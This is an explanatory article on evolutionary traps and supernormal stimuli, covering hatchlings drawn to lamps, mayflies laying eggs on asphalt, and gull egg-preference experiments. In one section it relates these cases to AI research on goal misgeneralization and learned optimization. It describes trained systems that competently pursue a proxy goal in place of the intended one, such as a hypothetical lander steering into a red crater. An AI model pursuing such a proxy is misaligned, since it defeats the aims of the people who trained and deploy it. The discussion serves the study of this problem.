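# Evolutionary traps and supernormal stimuli: how animals pursue proxies into harm without planning

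## Acting on cues without planning

Sea turtle hatchlings climb out of the sand at night and crawl toward the brighter horizon. On beaches without lamps, this response generally leads them to the water. When the brightest thing in view is a street lamp behind the beach, they crawl toward the lamp and away from the sea.

Many animals get into trouble by acting on misleading cues. Insects circle lamps, male beetles try to mate with beer bottles, and some birds prefer a giant model egg to their own. These behaviors are orderly, often skilful, and helped the animals for most of their species' history. Their surroundings have since changed, usually because of people, but the behaviors have stayed the same. The usual explanations don't involve any planning by the animal, so these cases are useful for understanding how a system can persistently pursue the wrong thing without planning how to get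 it.

### Why selection works through cues

Fitness is an organism's expected success in surviving and reproducing, and no animal can sense it directly. A songbird arriving at a possible nesting site in spring can see the leaves, the insects on them and whether other birds of its kind have settled nearby, but not how many chicks it will raise there. Features like these, which an animal can sense and responds to, are called *cues*. Other cues include brightness, size and polarized light, whose waves vibrate mostly in one plane, as happens when light reflects off water.

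According to *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape*, a useful cue for birds choosing where to breed must be reliable at the moment of choice and must correlate with the quality of the place later. Migrants are often short of time, so they rely on cues that let them assess a place quickly. Animals also use cues for timing, because those that have to migrate or breed before their food is plentiful need a signal in advance, such as day length. McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2011), in *Cues and the optimal timing of activities under environmental changes*, built a general model of how such a cue relates to the best date for an activity, and of how much fitness an animal loses by getting the date wrong.

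Selection can fit a response to a cue without the animal representing why the response works. If the brighter side of the beach is the seaward side on 95 nights in 100 (all numbers here are invented), hatchlings that crawl toward brightness reach the water on those 95 nights, while hatchlings that pick a side at random reach it on about 50. The hatchlings that crawl toward brightness leave more descendants, and after enough generations nearly every hatchling does the same. If a row of lamps is then put behind the beach, so that the brighter side is seaward on only 20 nights in 100, picking a side at random would work better. The hatchlings still crawl toward brightness, because their response depends on the brightness and not on how often the brighter side is seaward. Only further selection or learning could change the response.

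Brightness in this example is a *proxy*, something a system responds to or pursues that was associated with what selection or training favored but is not the same thing. The same feature can be called a cue because the animal senses it and a proxy because it stands in for something else. A response's *ancestral environment* is the set of conditions under which natural selection shaped it. Responses in the same animal may have evolved in different periods or places, so the animal need not have a single ancestral environment.

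Biologists who study human disturbance have built on this idea. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy* uses the phrase "Darwinian algorithms" for cue-response systems that past selection shaped and that can misfire in new conditions. *Rapid environmental change in games* presents the hypothesis that an animal's behavior after a rapid change depends on the cue-response systems its ancestors evolved. This is a hypothesis because nobody can directly observe that past selection.

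Responding to something new because it resembles a familiar cue can help an animal or harm it. In *Comparative cognition for conservationists*, Greggor, Clayton and colleagues (2014) give the example of prey that correctly flee an unfamiliar predator because it looks like a familiar one. The same reliance on resemblance leads fishes, turtles and seabirds to swallow plastic waste that matches their food in color, shape and motion, and die. Greggor and her coauthors also warn against assuming that all responses are automatic, because they think much behavior comes from an animal's past experience with new things.

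### The ethologists' vocabulary

Much of the language for these responses comes from ethology, the branch of zoology that studies animal behavior, typically in natural surroundings. Karolinska Institutet's *Press release* (1973), which announced a Nobel Prize for Karl von Frisch, Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen, describes the study of behavior in the decades before them as close to a dead end. Vitalists saw instincts as wise, inexplicable forces inside the organism. Reflexologists explained behavior in one-sidedly mechanical terms, while behaviorists attributed all variation in behavior to learning.

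A prize committee has some reason to understate what was known before its laureates, and these laureates did have forerunners. Reznikova (2023) recounts in *Information Theory Opens New Dimensions in Experimental Studies of Animal Behaviour* that Charles Otis Whitman and then Oskar Heinroth had already proposed that each species has its own elementary units of behavior. Heinroth counted a falcon's whole hunting raid, from the search to the catch, as one unit. Lorenz counted only the catch, and later called it a *fixed action pattern*, a stereotyped sequence of movements that an outside stimulus triggers.

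A *sign stimulus* is the small set of features that suffices to trigger an instinctive response. Male sticklebacks, small fish whose bellies turn red in the breeding season, will attack even a crude model of a fish if its underside is red. In the 1930s, Lorenz and Tinbergen proposed that animals have an innate releasing mechanism to explain this selectiveness. *Innate releasing mechanisms and fixed action patterns* (Ronacher, 2019) describes Lorenz's idea of the mechanism as either a neural filter that passes a few relevant stimuli out of many or a stored template for comparison with sensory input. Tinbergen was the experimenter of the two, and the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* credits him with using dummies to measure how strongly different stimuli elicit a given behavior pattern.

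Their best-known joint example is the greylag goose. *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* describes how a goose that sees an egg beside its nest stretches out its neck, places its beak over the egg and slowly rolls it back, moving the beak from side to side so that the egg does not slip away. If someone quickly pulls the egg out from under the beak, the goose still completes the movement and tucks nothing into the nest, although the behaviour looks like insight. The study's title, *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938), names two components. The pull toward the nest is the instinctive pattern, which continues once it has begun. The balancing is a *taxis*, a movement that a stimulus steers as it happens.

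A taxis can also steer the whole animal. Female crickets walk toward the song of a male, and Ronacher recounts that Johann Regen showed in Vienna in 1913 that the song alone is enough. Females approached the sound of a male singing over a telephone, though they could not see, smell or touch him. Regen had separated the cue from the male some two decades before Lorenz and Tinbergen supplied the terms. Researchers later studied the same walk by placing a cricket on top of a sphere half a meter across. Motors turned the sphere to keep the walking cricket on top, and the motor commands provided a record of its path. The first stages of the mechanism are quite small. The cricket's ears are in its forelegs, and nerve cells in the nearby ganglion inhibit one another, which sharpens the direction of the sound. Only two ascending neurons carry the result to the brain, where a network analyzes the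 song's rhythm.

Fixed action patterns are less fixed than their name suggests. Gull chicks peck soon after hatching, but Hailman found that subtle forms of experience influence the pecking. Reznikova cites this finding, along with later work questioning how fixed such patterns are. Some ethologists prefer the term *modal action patterns*, because the behavior follows a standard sequence but can vary between individuals.

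When a grasshopper sings, neurons descending from its brain fire steadily, without a rhythm, and activate a circuit in the thorax that produces the song's rhythm. Such circuits, called central pattern generators, can keep producing a rhythm after an experimenter cuts off all sensory input. This makes the behavior nearly fixed, though in an intact animal sensory feedback influences it to varying degrees.

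Some of Lorenz's theory has held up less well than his terms. Brigandt (2004), in *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz*, examines his claim that no transitions exist between instinctive and experience-based components of behavior. Lorenz came to this view between 1931 and 1937, and it contradicted every earlier account of instinct. For birds and other vertebrates, enthusiasm for the scheme faded after the early 1960s, probably, Ronacher thinks, because researchers found innate and learned components hard to tell apart. Lorenz also held that a motivational energy builds up behind each behavior until the animal discharges it. According to *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*, biologists have largely discarded the belief, based on this model, that instinctive urges drive most of what animals do. Some behaviors do rebound after deprivation; for example, chickens that have gone without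 dust-bathing make up for it later. The terms "sign stimulus" and "taxis" don't depend on any of this theory, and they remain useful for describing what an animal responds to and how.

### Controllers and search

Imagine two animals that live on a dry plain and need water. Until recently the only shiny things on the plain were ponds and streams.

The first animal has an eye on each side of its head. Let L be the amount of glare that reaches the left eye and R the amount that reaches the right. The animal walks forward and turns left at a rate proportional to L − R, so a negative value means it turns right. If there is a pond to the left, L exceeds R and the animal turns left. As it turns toward the pond, L and R become closer, the turning slows, and the animal ends up walking straight toward the glare. The difference L − R works as an error that the turning reduces, and nothing in the animal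 represents water. This animal is a *controller*, a mechanism that converts present input into action, often by reducing an error, without comparing predicted outcomes.

The second animal remembers the layout of the plain. When it is thirsty, it considers the available paths, predicts where each one ends, weighs the water it expects there against the length of the walk, and takes the best one. This is called *search*, which means generating possible actions or plans, predicting their outcomes, and choosing by comparing those outcomes.

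As long as only water shines, the two may behave so similarly that a casual observer could not tell them apart, so tests for planning have to create situations in which they would act differently. If an asphalt road then crosses the plain, it shines more than any pond in the low sun. The first animal turns until L equals R and walks onto the asphalt. It finds no water there, but it has no input for the absence of water, so it keeps following the glare. The second animal also considers the road. If it remembers that the shiny strip runs over a hill and that water does not lie on slopes, it predicts that it would find no water there and goes down a gully to the stream.

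An animal that searches can still pursue a proxy into harm. If everything shiny the second animal has met was wet, it may predict water on the road and go there as promptly as the first. Alternatively, its predictions could be right and its scoring of outcomes wrong. If selection had left it scoring paths by how much shine lies at the end, it would correctly predict dry asphalt and choose it anyway. If a fence ran along the road, the first animal would push against the wire, whereas the second would look for the gate. Search makes an animal better at reaching whatever it scores highly, which helps only if the score still correlates with fitness.

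Some aquatic insects lay their eggs on roads and buildings that reflect polarized light more strongly than streams do, and the eggs die. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* calls these insects perhaps the most compelling examples of animals choosing a habitat that lowers their fitness.

Abram Demski makes a related distinction in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try out many options, and only the final choice matters. A control process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, follows only one path, and every step along it matters. Demski counts thermostats as control processes and describes plants as very complex thermostats, which achieve complicated things with no apparent target written down anywhere in them. A chess program does both, because it plays one real game but chooses its moves by searching through many possible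 ones. Demski offers no precise definition and says he is probably still somewhat confused about the matter, so the distinction is best taken as rough. Natural selection is a selection process in his sense, since it tries out genomes and keeps what survives, but it can produce an animal that does no searching.

Evolutionary traps matter to AI researchers because training, like natural selection, favors whatever gets good results, and a system that pursues a proxy gets good results as long as the proxy holds. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) studies what can happen when it stops holding. Roughly, goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Researchers disagree about how far this danger depends on search inside the system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine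 Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) concentrates on systems that search internally for whatever scores high on an explicit objective. It distinguishes them from most organisms, which it describes as only carrying out heuristics that evolution has selected. A footnote concedes that it is unclear whether search is necessary, or even sufficient, for the coherent but unsafe objectives that concern the paper. Matthew Barnett's *malign generalization without internal search* responds with an imaginary lunar lander whose landing pad was always red in training. The lander follows a few simple rules for steering toward red ground, and in use it steers competently into a red crater. In the discussion of that post, Hubinger accepts that simple examples like this exist, but he still thinks a system needs optimization to become capable enough to pose a serious risk, though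 he calls himself pretty uncertain about it. Demski thinks a system without internal search might still be severely misaligned, though it would not get there by planning a betrayal.

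## What counts as an evolutionary trap

Biologists call cases like the hatchlings' crawl toward a street lamp *evolutionary traps*. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) explain in *Ecological and evolutionary traps* that animals use cues to make decisions, and that a cue can stop predicting a good outcome when people suddenly alter an animal's surroundings. An animal is in an evolutionary trap if it keeps responding to such a cue and survives or reproduces less well as a result. The decision can be about anything, including food, mates or when to migrate. If it is about where to live, the trap is also an *ecological trap*, as when a bird settles in a dangerous wood because the wood looks leafy.

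The term "ecological trap" is narrower than "evolutionary trap" and older. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, trace it to the 1970s, when an early study described ducks that nested among gulls on islands. The ducks' eggs hatched well, but many of the young then died. Some later writers defined ecological traps by their effect on a population. Robertson and Hutto object that a trap is defined by how individual animals choose, whether or not the population then shrinks.

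### The same rule in two environments

Imagine an insect that lays its eggs on anything shiny. Eggs on water gain it 10 units of fitness, and eggs on anything else lose it 10. (These numbers, and those in the next few paragraphs, are invented.) If p is the share of shiny surfaces that are water, the average payoff from laying is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

When 90% of shiny surfaces are water, laying eggs on them has an average payoff of 8. Suppose people then build roads and greenhouses and park cars until only 20% of shiny surfaces are water. The average payoff falls to −6. Like the hatchlings, the insect follows the same rule as competently as before, and only p, the share of shiny surfaces that are water, has changed. The average payoff becomes negative when p falls below 0.5.

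Real insects can tell more than shiny from dull. Signal detection theory describes how best to act on a signal that is only partly reliable. Laying on a road is a false alarm, and flying past a pond is a miss. Suppose that 80% of water surfaces give the insect a strong signal and 20% a weak one, while other surfaces give a strong signal 20% of the time and a weak one 80%. In the old landscape, where nearly everything shiny is water, a strong signal comes from water 97% of the time and a weak one 69% of the time. Laying is beneficial on average in both cases, so selection would favor insects that lay on both signals. In the new landscape, a strong signal comes from water only 50% of the time and a weak one 6%. An insect adapted to these conditions would ignore weak signals, and laying on strong ones would bring it no net benefit on average. But insects shaped by selection in the old landscape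 still lay on both.

Whether laying is worthwhile depends on the size of the possible gains and losses as well as their odds. If a misplaced clutch lost the animal 2 units instead of 10, laying would be worthwhile whenever the chance of water was above one in six. Selection can therefore favor an animal that makes many such mistakes, provided each does little harm. That animal is in trouble if the mistakes later become more common or more harmful.

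Pete Trimmer, Sean Ehlman, Andrew Sih and colleagues have modeled animals' responses to human disturbance along these lines. *Rapid environmental change in games* describes the general procedure, in which the modeler chooses a rule that links cues to behavior, sets its parameters as though selection had tuned them to the old conditions, changes the environment while keeping the rule, and works out how the animal fares. The modeled animal can respond well to the new conditions or fall into a trap, depending on how closely they match the old ones.

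This requires knowing the rule, which may not be clear from past behavior. In the paper's example, animals contest food worth 1 unit, each is either aggressive or docile, and an escalated fight does 2 units of harm. At first, half of all behavior is aggressive and the average payoff is 0.25 per encounter. Three different populations could fit this description. In the first, half the animals are always aggressive. In the second, every animal is aggressive at random half the time. In the third, each animal adjusts its aggression to the value of the food. An observer who only counted aggressive encounters would get the same total in all three. If the food then loses half its value, the aggressive animals in the first population lose 0.125 per encounter and the docile ones gain 0.125. In the second, the average payoff falls to zero. In the third, aggression drops to a quarter of encounters and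 every animal averages 0.1875.

### Equal-preference and severe traps

Robertson and Hutto divide traps by what the animal prefers. In an *equal-preference trap*, it is as likely to choose the worse option as the better one, while in a *severe trap* it prefers the worse one. They give the example of an animal that chooses where to live by shrub density. If a replanting program makes a poor site as dense as a good one, the animal settles in either. If the program makes the poor site denser than the good one, the animal leaves the good site for the poor one. A severe trap should harm a population more because it also draws animals away from places where they would have done well.

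They describe three ways a trap can form. A poor place can become more attractive without getting any better, as with the shrubs. A good place can get worse while its cues stay the same. For example, if foresters spray a wood to kill insects, the leaves stay green, but an insect-eating bird that settled there because of the leaves will find little to feed its chicks. Both changes can also happen at once, as they would if the spray made the leaves glisten and look fresher than usual.

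Evolutionary traps mostly follow sudden environmental changes, but Robertson and Hutto don't think a recent change is strictly necessary. If a patch of poor habitat is small and surrounded by good habitat, few animals settle in it, so selection against preferring it is weak and the trap could last a long time.

### What falls outside the definition

Environmental change can also make an animal avoid a place where it would do well, which ecologists call a *perceptual trap*. The standard example is the lesser prairie-chicken, a grouse of the North American grasslands. Herbicide thins the shrubs in its habitat and leaves more grass for cattle, and hens then tend to avoid the treated ground. Hens that nest there lay about as many eggs as hens elsewhere and succeed about as often. In signal detection terms, this error is a miss, because the animal passes up good habitat.

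Some harm is bad luck rather than a trap. A hatchling on an unlit beach will occasionally crawl the wrong way, because brightness was never a perfect guide to the sea. The hatchling is not in a trap as long as following brightness works better on average than the alternatives. An animal is also not in a trap if it has nothing better to choose. In *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, Robertson and Blumstein say that an animal drawn to poor habitat when no other is available is making the best of a bad situation.

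Evolved deception is harder to distinguish from a trap. Some orchids have flowers that look and smell like female wasps, and males carry pollen between the flowers as they try to mate with them. Robertson and Hutto point out that mimicry, like traps, is possible because animals act on cues that can mislead them. Mimicry and traps differ in their history. Selection favored the orchids' resemblance to wasps, and over the same generations it could act on the wasps, for instance by favoring males that were harder to fool. When a male beetle tries to mate with a beer bottle, the resemblance is accidental and the beetle's ancestors never encountered a bottle. The distinction is less clear for introduced species, whose appearance may be the product of long selection and still be new to the animals they meet. Robertson and Blumstein count introduced species among the leading causes of traps, often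 because local animals fail to avoid unfamiliar predators or diseases.

### What a study has to show

To demonstrate a trap, a study must show that animals prefer the worse option, or at least fail to prefer the better one. It must also show that animals that take the worse option survive or reproduce less well than those that take another available option. Many studies have shown only the second part.

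Preference is hard to measure because it is easy to confuse with population density. Field biologists often assume that animals prefer a crowded habitat, but dominant animals may have taken the best habitat and forced the others to crowd together elsewhere. Robertson and Hutto recommend choice experiments. When those are not possible, they suggest checking which habitat migrants fill first in spring, or which one older and dominant animals hold and return to. They applied these standards to 45 papers that either claimed to show an ecological trap or that other authors had cited as showing one. Only eight had a reasonable measure of preference, and eighteen relied on density. Five had put out artificial nests to see how many predators found them, which cannot measure preference because no bird chose the sites.

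Five of the 45 papers passed every test. One was about indigo buntings, small songbirds that like forest edges. Researchers cut clearings of different shapes, and those with more edge attracted older males, which tended to return in later years. Birds that nested there raised fewer young, presumably because nest predators like edges too. The goldeneye, a duck that nests in tree holes, was a promising case that failed. Females preferred nest sites near the shore and the forest edge, but the researchers could detect no harm to them.

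Even a measured cost requires careful interpretation, because a nest site that is bad this year may be good over a lifetime of breeding. Robertson and Hutto warn against inferring a long-term decline from a loss in one season.

By 2019 the literature was much larger. Robertson and Blumstein found 594 papers by searching for the two terms and following citations to and from three central papers. Of these, 43 papers, covering 100 species, gave clear evidence both of preference (equal or strong) for a poor option and of its effect on survival or reproduction. The count also required that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, had assessed the animal, so a paper could be excluded even if its evidence was clear.

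About half of the trapped species were threatened. Robertson and Blumstein give 50% in their text and 53% beside their chart, against 12% of birds, 20% of mammals, 41% of amphibians and 35% of the reptiles they used for comparison. They do not claim this shows that traps push species toward extinction. Biologists pay more attention to rare animals, so they are more likely to notice a trap that affects one. The roads, farms and lights that create traps also destroy habitat and kill animals directly, so a species could be both trapped and threatened without the trap causing the threat. And since the 100 species came from 43 papers, some papers must have contributed several, possibly related ones facing the same danger, so the species are not 100 independent cases.

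Following a trapped population over time would provide better evidence. Robertson and Blumstein know of few such studies and say the belief that traps cause declines rests almost entirely on simulations. But they think traps destroyed or nearly destroyed a population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies and one of the last two populations of the Be'er Sheva fringe-fingered lizard. People had planted trees in the lizard's preferred habitat, giving predatory birds places to perch.

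How a trap arises may affect how dangerous it is. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012) presents a model in which damaging a habitat that animals already prefer is more likely to lead to extinction than adding a new habitat that is attractive but bad. Populations in the model also have considerable scope to survive by evolving quickly.

### Mayflies on dry roads

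Asphalt is among the best-studied traps for aquatic insects, and it is a good test of the definition because the cue is easy to measure. Light reflected off a smooth horizontal surface vibrates mostly horizontally. The *degree of polarization* measures how far one direction of vibration dominates, from 0% to 100%. It is usually higher for light reflected off dark surfaces than pale ones, because pale materials also scatter back a lot of unpolarized light. For most of these insects' history, a large surface reflecting strongly and horizontally polarized light was almost always water.

 

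*Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes six species at a mountain creek near Budapest, where a road runs one to five meters from the water. Above the asphalt, males dipped to touch the surface as they do over water, and females performed their egg-laying flight. A female crossing a smooth, dark patch would turn back at its border. Entomologists had long known that mayflies gather over roads, but their two explanations did not account for the egg-laying. Some thought the insects use a road as a landmark for swarming, but mayflies do not lay eggs on their landmarks. Others thought a wet road shines like water, but these mayflies also laid on completely dry roads.

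In May and June of 1996 and 1997, Kriska and colleagues laid sheets of different materials on the road and changed their order at random. Each sheet measured one meter by two meters, with half a meter between sheets. They counted how many mayflies landed on a ten-centimeter square of each sheet in 30 seconds. The table shows totals from 24 such counts of one species, *Rhithrogena semicolorata*, on the evening of 11 May 1997. Brightness is relative to the aluminum foil.

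| Surface | Brightness | Degree of polarization | Landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% | 651 |
| Matt black cloth | 24% | 9% | 29 |
| Aluminum foil | 100% | 3% | 12 |
| Matt white cloth | 100% | 3% | 2 |

Neither brightness nor darkness explains why the mayflies chose the plastic. The foil and the white cloth were brighter, and the black cloth was about as dark. On another evening, a slightly shiny black cloth with a degree of polarization of 15% drew 38 landings, while the plastic drew 217. The degree of polarization was about 31% for dry asphalt and 51% for wet asphalt.

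Further checks ruled out other explanations. The sheets did not differ in temperature. White plastic of the same material as the black, and so presumably with the same smell, attracted almost no mayflies. When the researchers held the black sheet upright, so that the light it reflected was no longer horizontally polarized, the swarm ignored it. They also netted mayflies over the black plastic. Those they released on other kinds of sheet flew back to it, but those they released on a second black sheet resumed mating and laying eggs there. After swarming, mayflies looking only for a place to rest settled on all the materials alike, so their response to polarized light is specific to reproduction.

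A female's packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all the eggs laid on asphalt die. The evidence that mayflies prefer the road to the creek is less complete. None of the test sheets was water, so the counts identify the cue that attracts mayflies but don't compare a road with a creek. Kriska and colleagues did measure the light from both. Ripples, stones and shade made the creek's polarization patchy, while the road's was more uniform and nearly horizontal throughout, so the road may resemble an ideal water surface better than the creek does. Robertson and Hutto treat this as one of their strongest cases of a severe trap. The mayflies laid on both the road and the creek, which is enough for an equal-preference trap. They may plausibly prefer the road, but the experiment did not test this directly.

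### Lamps, solar panels and a doubtful case

At night a road reflects little light unless a lamp shines on it. Szaz, Horvath and colleagues (2015), in *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo*, studied a bridge over the Danube whose lamps draw huge swarms of mayflies away from the river. The asphalt polarizes the lamplight, and the insects lay their eggs on the roadway. Robertson, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *The interface of ecological novelty and behavioral context*, argue that lamplight and polarization work together. On their account, insects use moonlight to guide their flight and polarized light to find water, and a lamp over asphalt imitates both, which can make the road more attractive as a place to lay eggs. Whether insects at lamps are steering by a false moon is disputed, but the combined effect does not depend on it. The review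 *Pollution impacts on water bugs (Nepomorpha, Gerromorpha)* cites an experiment in which light and polarization reinforced each other in attracting six species of water bug at night. *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* notes that species differ widely in their susceptibility to each kind of light.

Glass and solar panels also polarize light. Some caddis flies gather even on upright panes of glass, which puzzled researchers because the insects must return to horizontal water to lay. Robertson and Blumstein report that aquatic insects preferred to lay on solar panels in experiments from 2010, which also tested a less attractive design. A university press release, *Solar panels can attract breeding water insects* (2010), warned that local populations could collapse. But the experiments measured only how attractive the panels were, not their effects on reproduction,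 as a summary on the Czech environmental site Enviweb points out. Eggs laid on a hot, dry panel presumably die, but the size of the loss and its effect on populations are still unknown.

A recent field experiment suggests that the mayfly results may not apply to every insect that breeds in water. In *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) worked at 20 sites in western Mexico, ranging from a nature reserve with no cars to a town with hundreds. At each site they set out four metal trays beside natural water. Two were painted green and polarized up to about 80% of the light they reflected, while the other two had a steel base and polarized about 20%. One tray of each kind held water and the other was dry, so an insect could choose water, polarization, both or neither.

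Most of the species living at the sites never used the trays. Of the four most common visitors, only a damselfly showed a preference for the green trays, and the statistical support was weak. It usually perches on leaves, so it may simply like green. Insects from places with more cars showed no clear difference in response from those in the reserve. A difference might have appeared if populations near cars had already evolved to avoid surfaces that look like water.

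Robertson and Hutto, however, describe earlier choice experiments in which dragonflies went to crude and waste oil even with water nearby, and died when they landed. The Mexican trays were small and stood half a meter from real water, and the researchers mostly counted perching, patrolling and fighting by males. Of the 136 insects they recorded, 130 were male. They saw only one female lay eggs, and she laid in both the strongly and the weakly polarizing water trays.

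## Supernormal stimuli: eggs, beaks and beer bottles

Newly hatched gull chicks peck at a parent's bill, and the parent regurgitates food. In experiments, chicks peck faster at a thin red rod with white bands than at the bill. The rod is a *supernormal stimulus*, one that draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved.

This definition concerns the strength of a response, while the definition of an evolutionary trap concerns harm. A chick that pecks at a rod for a minute has responded to a supernormal stimulus but is not in a trap. It loses very little, because the experimenter then puts it back in the nest and its parents feed it. Turtle hatchlings that crawl toward a street lamp are in a trap, but they may respond no more strongly to the lamp than they would to the sea, in which case the lamp is not a supernormal stimulus. The two categories overlap when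 an animal responds more strongly to something new than to the natural thing and is worse off for it.

Strictly, a supernormal stimulus is one that attracts an animal more than the real thing does. People often use "supernormal" for any artificial object that fools an animal, but the stricter meaning is worth keeping because an object can fool an animal while attracting it less than the real thing does. The three most famous examples, giant eggs, painted beaks and beer bottles, differ a good deal in how well they meet the strict definition.

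### What counts as a stronger response

Let R(s) be the strength of an animal's response to a stimulus s, and let n be the natural stimulus. Then s is supernormal if

R(s) > R(n).

An experiment therefore has to include n, or a stand-in that works as well as n. Many striking experiments with models do not.

Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, describes David Lack's work on English robins. Robins holding a territory attacked a tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin, whose breast was brown. This shows how much the attack depends on red, but not that the tuft is supernormal, because the young robin lacked the most important feature. The natural stimulus is a red-breasted intruder, which might well provoke more attacks than the tuft. Male sticklebacks courted a crude model with a swollen belly more intensely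 than a real dead female with a flat one, but a test for supernormality would have needed a female full of eggs.

R is also hard to measure. The obvious method is to present two objects together and see which one the animal picks, but an animal often reacts to whichever it sees first. Tinbergen also found that a choice test can hide a real difference. To find out whether the scent organs of male grayling butterflies stimulate females to mate, he removed the organs from half of a group of males and put all the males in with females. The females accepted scentless males as often as normal ones. But he saw that a normal male would court a female and a scentless one would then come up and mate with her. When he presented the two kinds of male in turn, the normal males were markedly more successful, though he ran only a few tests.

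Presenting objects in turn can also distort the results. An animal stays aroused for some minutes after responding to a strong model, so it may respond more strongly to a weak model shown next than it otherwise would. Tinbergen advised letting the animal rest between tests, or testing a different drive in between.

An animal's response to a model also depends on its internal state. A captive corn crake, a bird of European meadows, once mated with the hand of Magdalena Heinroth, who had reared it with her husband Oskar. Tinbergen attributed such cases to a very strong drive, which lowers the threshold until the animal responds to anything that offers the minimum stimulus. A vigorous response to a model is therefore poor evidence that the model is as effective a stimulus as the real thing, let alone a better one.

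### Eggs

The early egg tests included real or normal-looking eggs for comparison. In the 1930s Otto Koehler and A. Zagarus offered ringed plovers, small shorebirds that nest on open ground, a choice between eggs of the usual kind and artificial ones. The plover's own eggs are light brown with darker brown spots, but the birds preferred white eggs with black spots. Tinbergen gave oystercatchers, which are larger shorebirds, a choice of three eggs: one the size of their own, one the size of a herring gull's, and one twice as long and twice as wide as the gull's. The birds chose the largest most of the time, although it had about eight times the volume of the gull's egg and was far too big for an oystercatcher to brood properly. Oystercatchers also preferred a clutch of five eggs to their usual three.

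These tests established that birds can prefer an egg unlike any they lay, but revealed little about how much each feature contributes. The herring gull studies went much further. Ruwet's *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* (1999) describes a long succession of them, first by Tinbergen's group at Leiden between 1935 and 1949, then by a group at Groningen under Gerard Baerends and Rudolf Drent, who spent twelve breeding seasons on the problem between 1951 and 1974. Baerends had been Tinbergen's pupil. According to the University of Groningen museum's page *Baerends' eggs*, he decorated about 200 fake eggs with different patterns and also made glass, square and giant eggs. He and his students swapped them for real ones in a gull colony on Terschelling, an island off the Dutch coast.

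A herring gull that finds an egg just outside its nest will roll it back in, much as a greylag goose does. The Groningen group placed two model eggs on the rim of the nest and recorded which one the gull retrieved first. A gull may favor one side of the rim whatever lies there, and Baerends and his colleague Jaap Kruijt used this bias to measure preferences. If a gull kept taking the egg from its favored side, they could put a larger egg on the other side and see how much extra size it took to change the bird's choice. The same method works for other features. If a gull prefers a green egg to a brown egg of equal size, the experimenter can enlarge the brown one until the gull is equally likely to take either. The difference in size then measures how strongly the gull prefers green.

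Each test thus depended on how the gull had responded to the one before, and the group called this playing chess with the gulls. Delius (1984) reviewed *The Herring Gull and its Egg*, the second part of the group's monograph, and thought the editors, Baerends and Drent, had not explained the method's rules well enough for others to repeat it easily. He also thought the sample protocols suggested a good deal of arbitrariness, though he added that good ethologists are usually better than standard methods.

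The main effects that he reports are these:

| Feature of the model | Effect on retrieval |
|---|---|
| Size, from half to twice the normal length | Larger models did better, but the gulls also had a weaker tendency to prefer the normal size |
| Proportions | Models broader or longer than a normal egg did slightly worse |
| Shape | Cylinders and prisms did worse than egg shapes, though gulls still retrieved and incubated them |
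| Background color | Green did best, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red |
| Speckling | More, smaller and darker speckles did better, as did a lighter background beneath them |

Gulls seem to have two tendencies in responding to egg size, so its effect is less simple than the oystercatcher's giant egg suggests. One tendency favors bigger eggs, at least up to double size, and the other favors eggs of ordinary size. Baerends and his colleagues attributed the second to fear, because the gulls behaved as though the largest models frightened them. If that is right, a gull could find a very large egg highly attractive as an egg and still sometimes choose a smaller one because it hesitates to approach the large one.

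The gulls in the monograph had a definite order of preference among colors, and the worst colors could make them stop incubating altogether. Speckling affected their choices too. The museum's account, written for visitors, says that gulls respond to shape and size and don't care much about the dots or the color. It is right that size and shape matter, but the monograph is much the better authority on color.

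The museum's version is closer to an older result. In 1937 Tinbergen and H. L. Booy tested herring gulls with eggs of different colors and found that blue, yellow, black and white ones were equally effective. Tinbergen called the effect of color negligible, except for red. Gulls throw red objects out of their nests, for reasons he could not explain, and when he gave them a red wooden egg of normal size and shape, they alternated between starting to sit on it and pecking hard at it. A gull that managed to settle stayed, because it could now feel the egg and the color no longer influenced it.

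The difference may be because the Groningen method was more sensitive. A gull may be willing to sit on either a blue egg or a yellow one, yet still take the yellow one first when both are on the rim. Tinbergen made a similar point when he criticized other people's experiments. Several stimuli usually act together, so a stimulus may have an effect even if the animal still responds without it. He called this combined action *heterogeneous summation*. A male grayling, for example, is more likely to pursue a potential mate if she is dark, if she flutters and if she is close. A white paper model that glides smoothly attracts few males, and painting it dark increases its appeal about as much as making it flutter.

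The gull responds to eggs in much the same way. When the group varied size, shape, color and speckling together, each feature added separately to the egg's attractiveness. They then combined the best features into a green egg, 50% larger than normal and densely covered with dark speckles. Delius reports that it was clearly supernormal compared with real eggs.

The comparison with real eggs matters because the group's standard models were less attractive than the eggs they imitated. Delius complains that nobody adequately explained why. Suppose that a real egg has an attractiveness of 10 and a standard model has 8 (these numbers are invented). Making the model larger adds 1.5, painting it green adds 1, and giving it denser, darker speckles adds another 1.5. Any one of these changes would make the model more attractive than the standard one but still less attractive than the real egg. All three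 together would bring it to 12, above the real egg. An experimenter who used only models might call all four changed models supernormal, although only the one with all three changes is.

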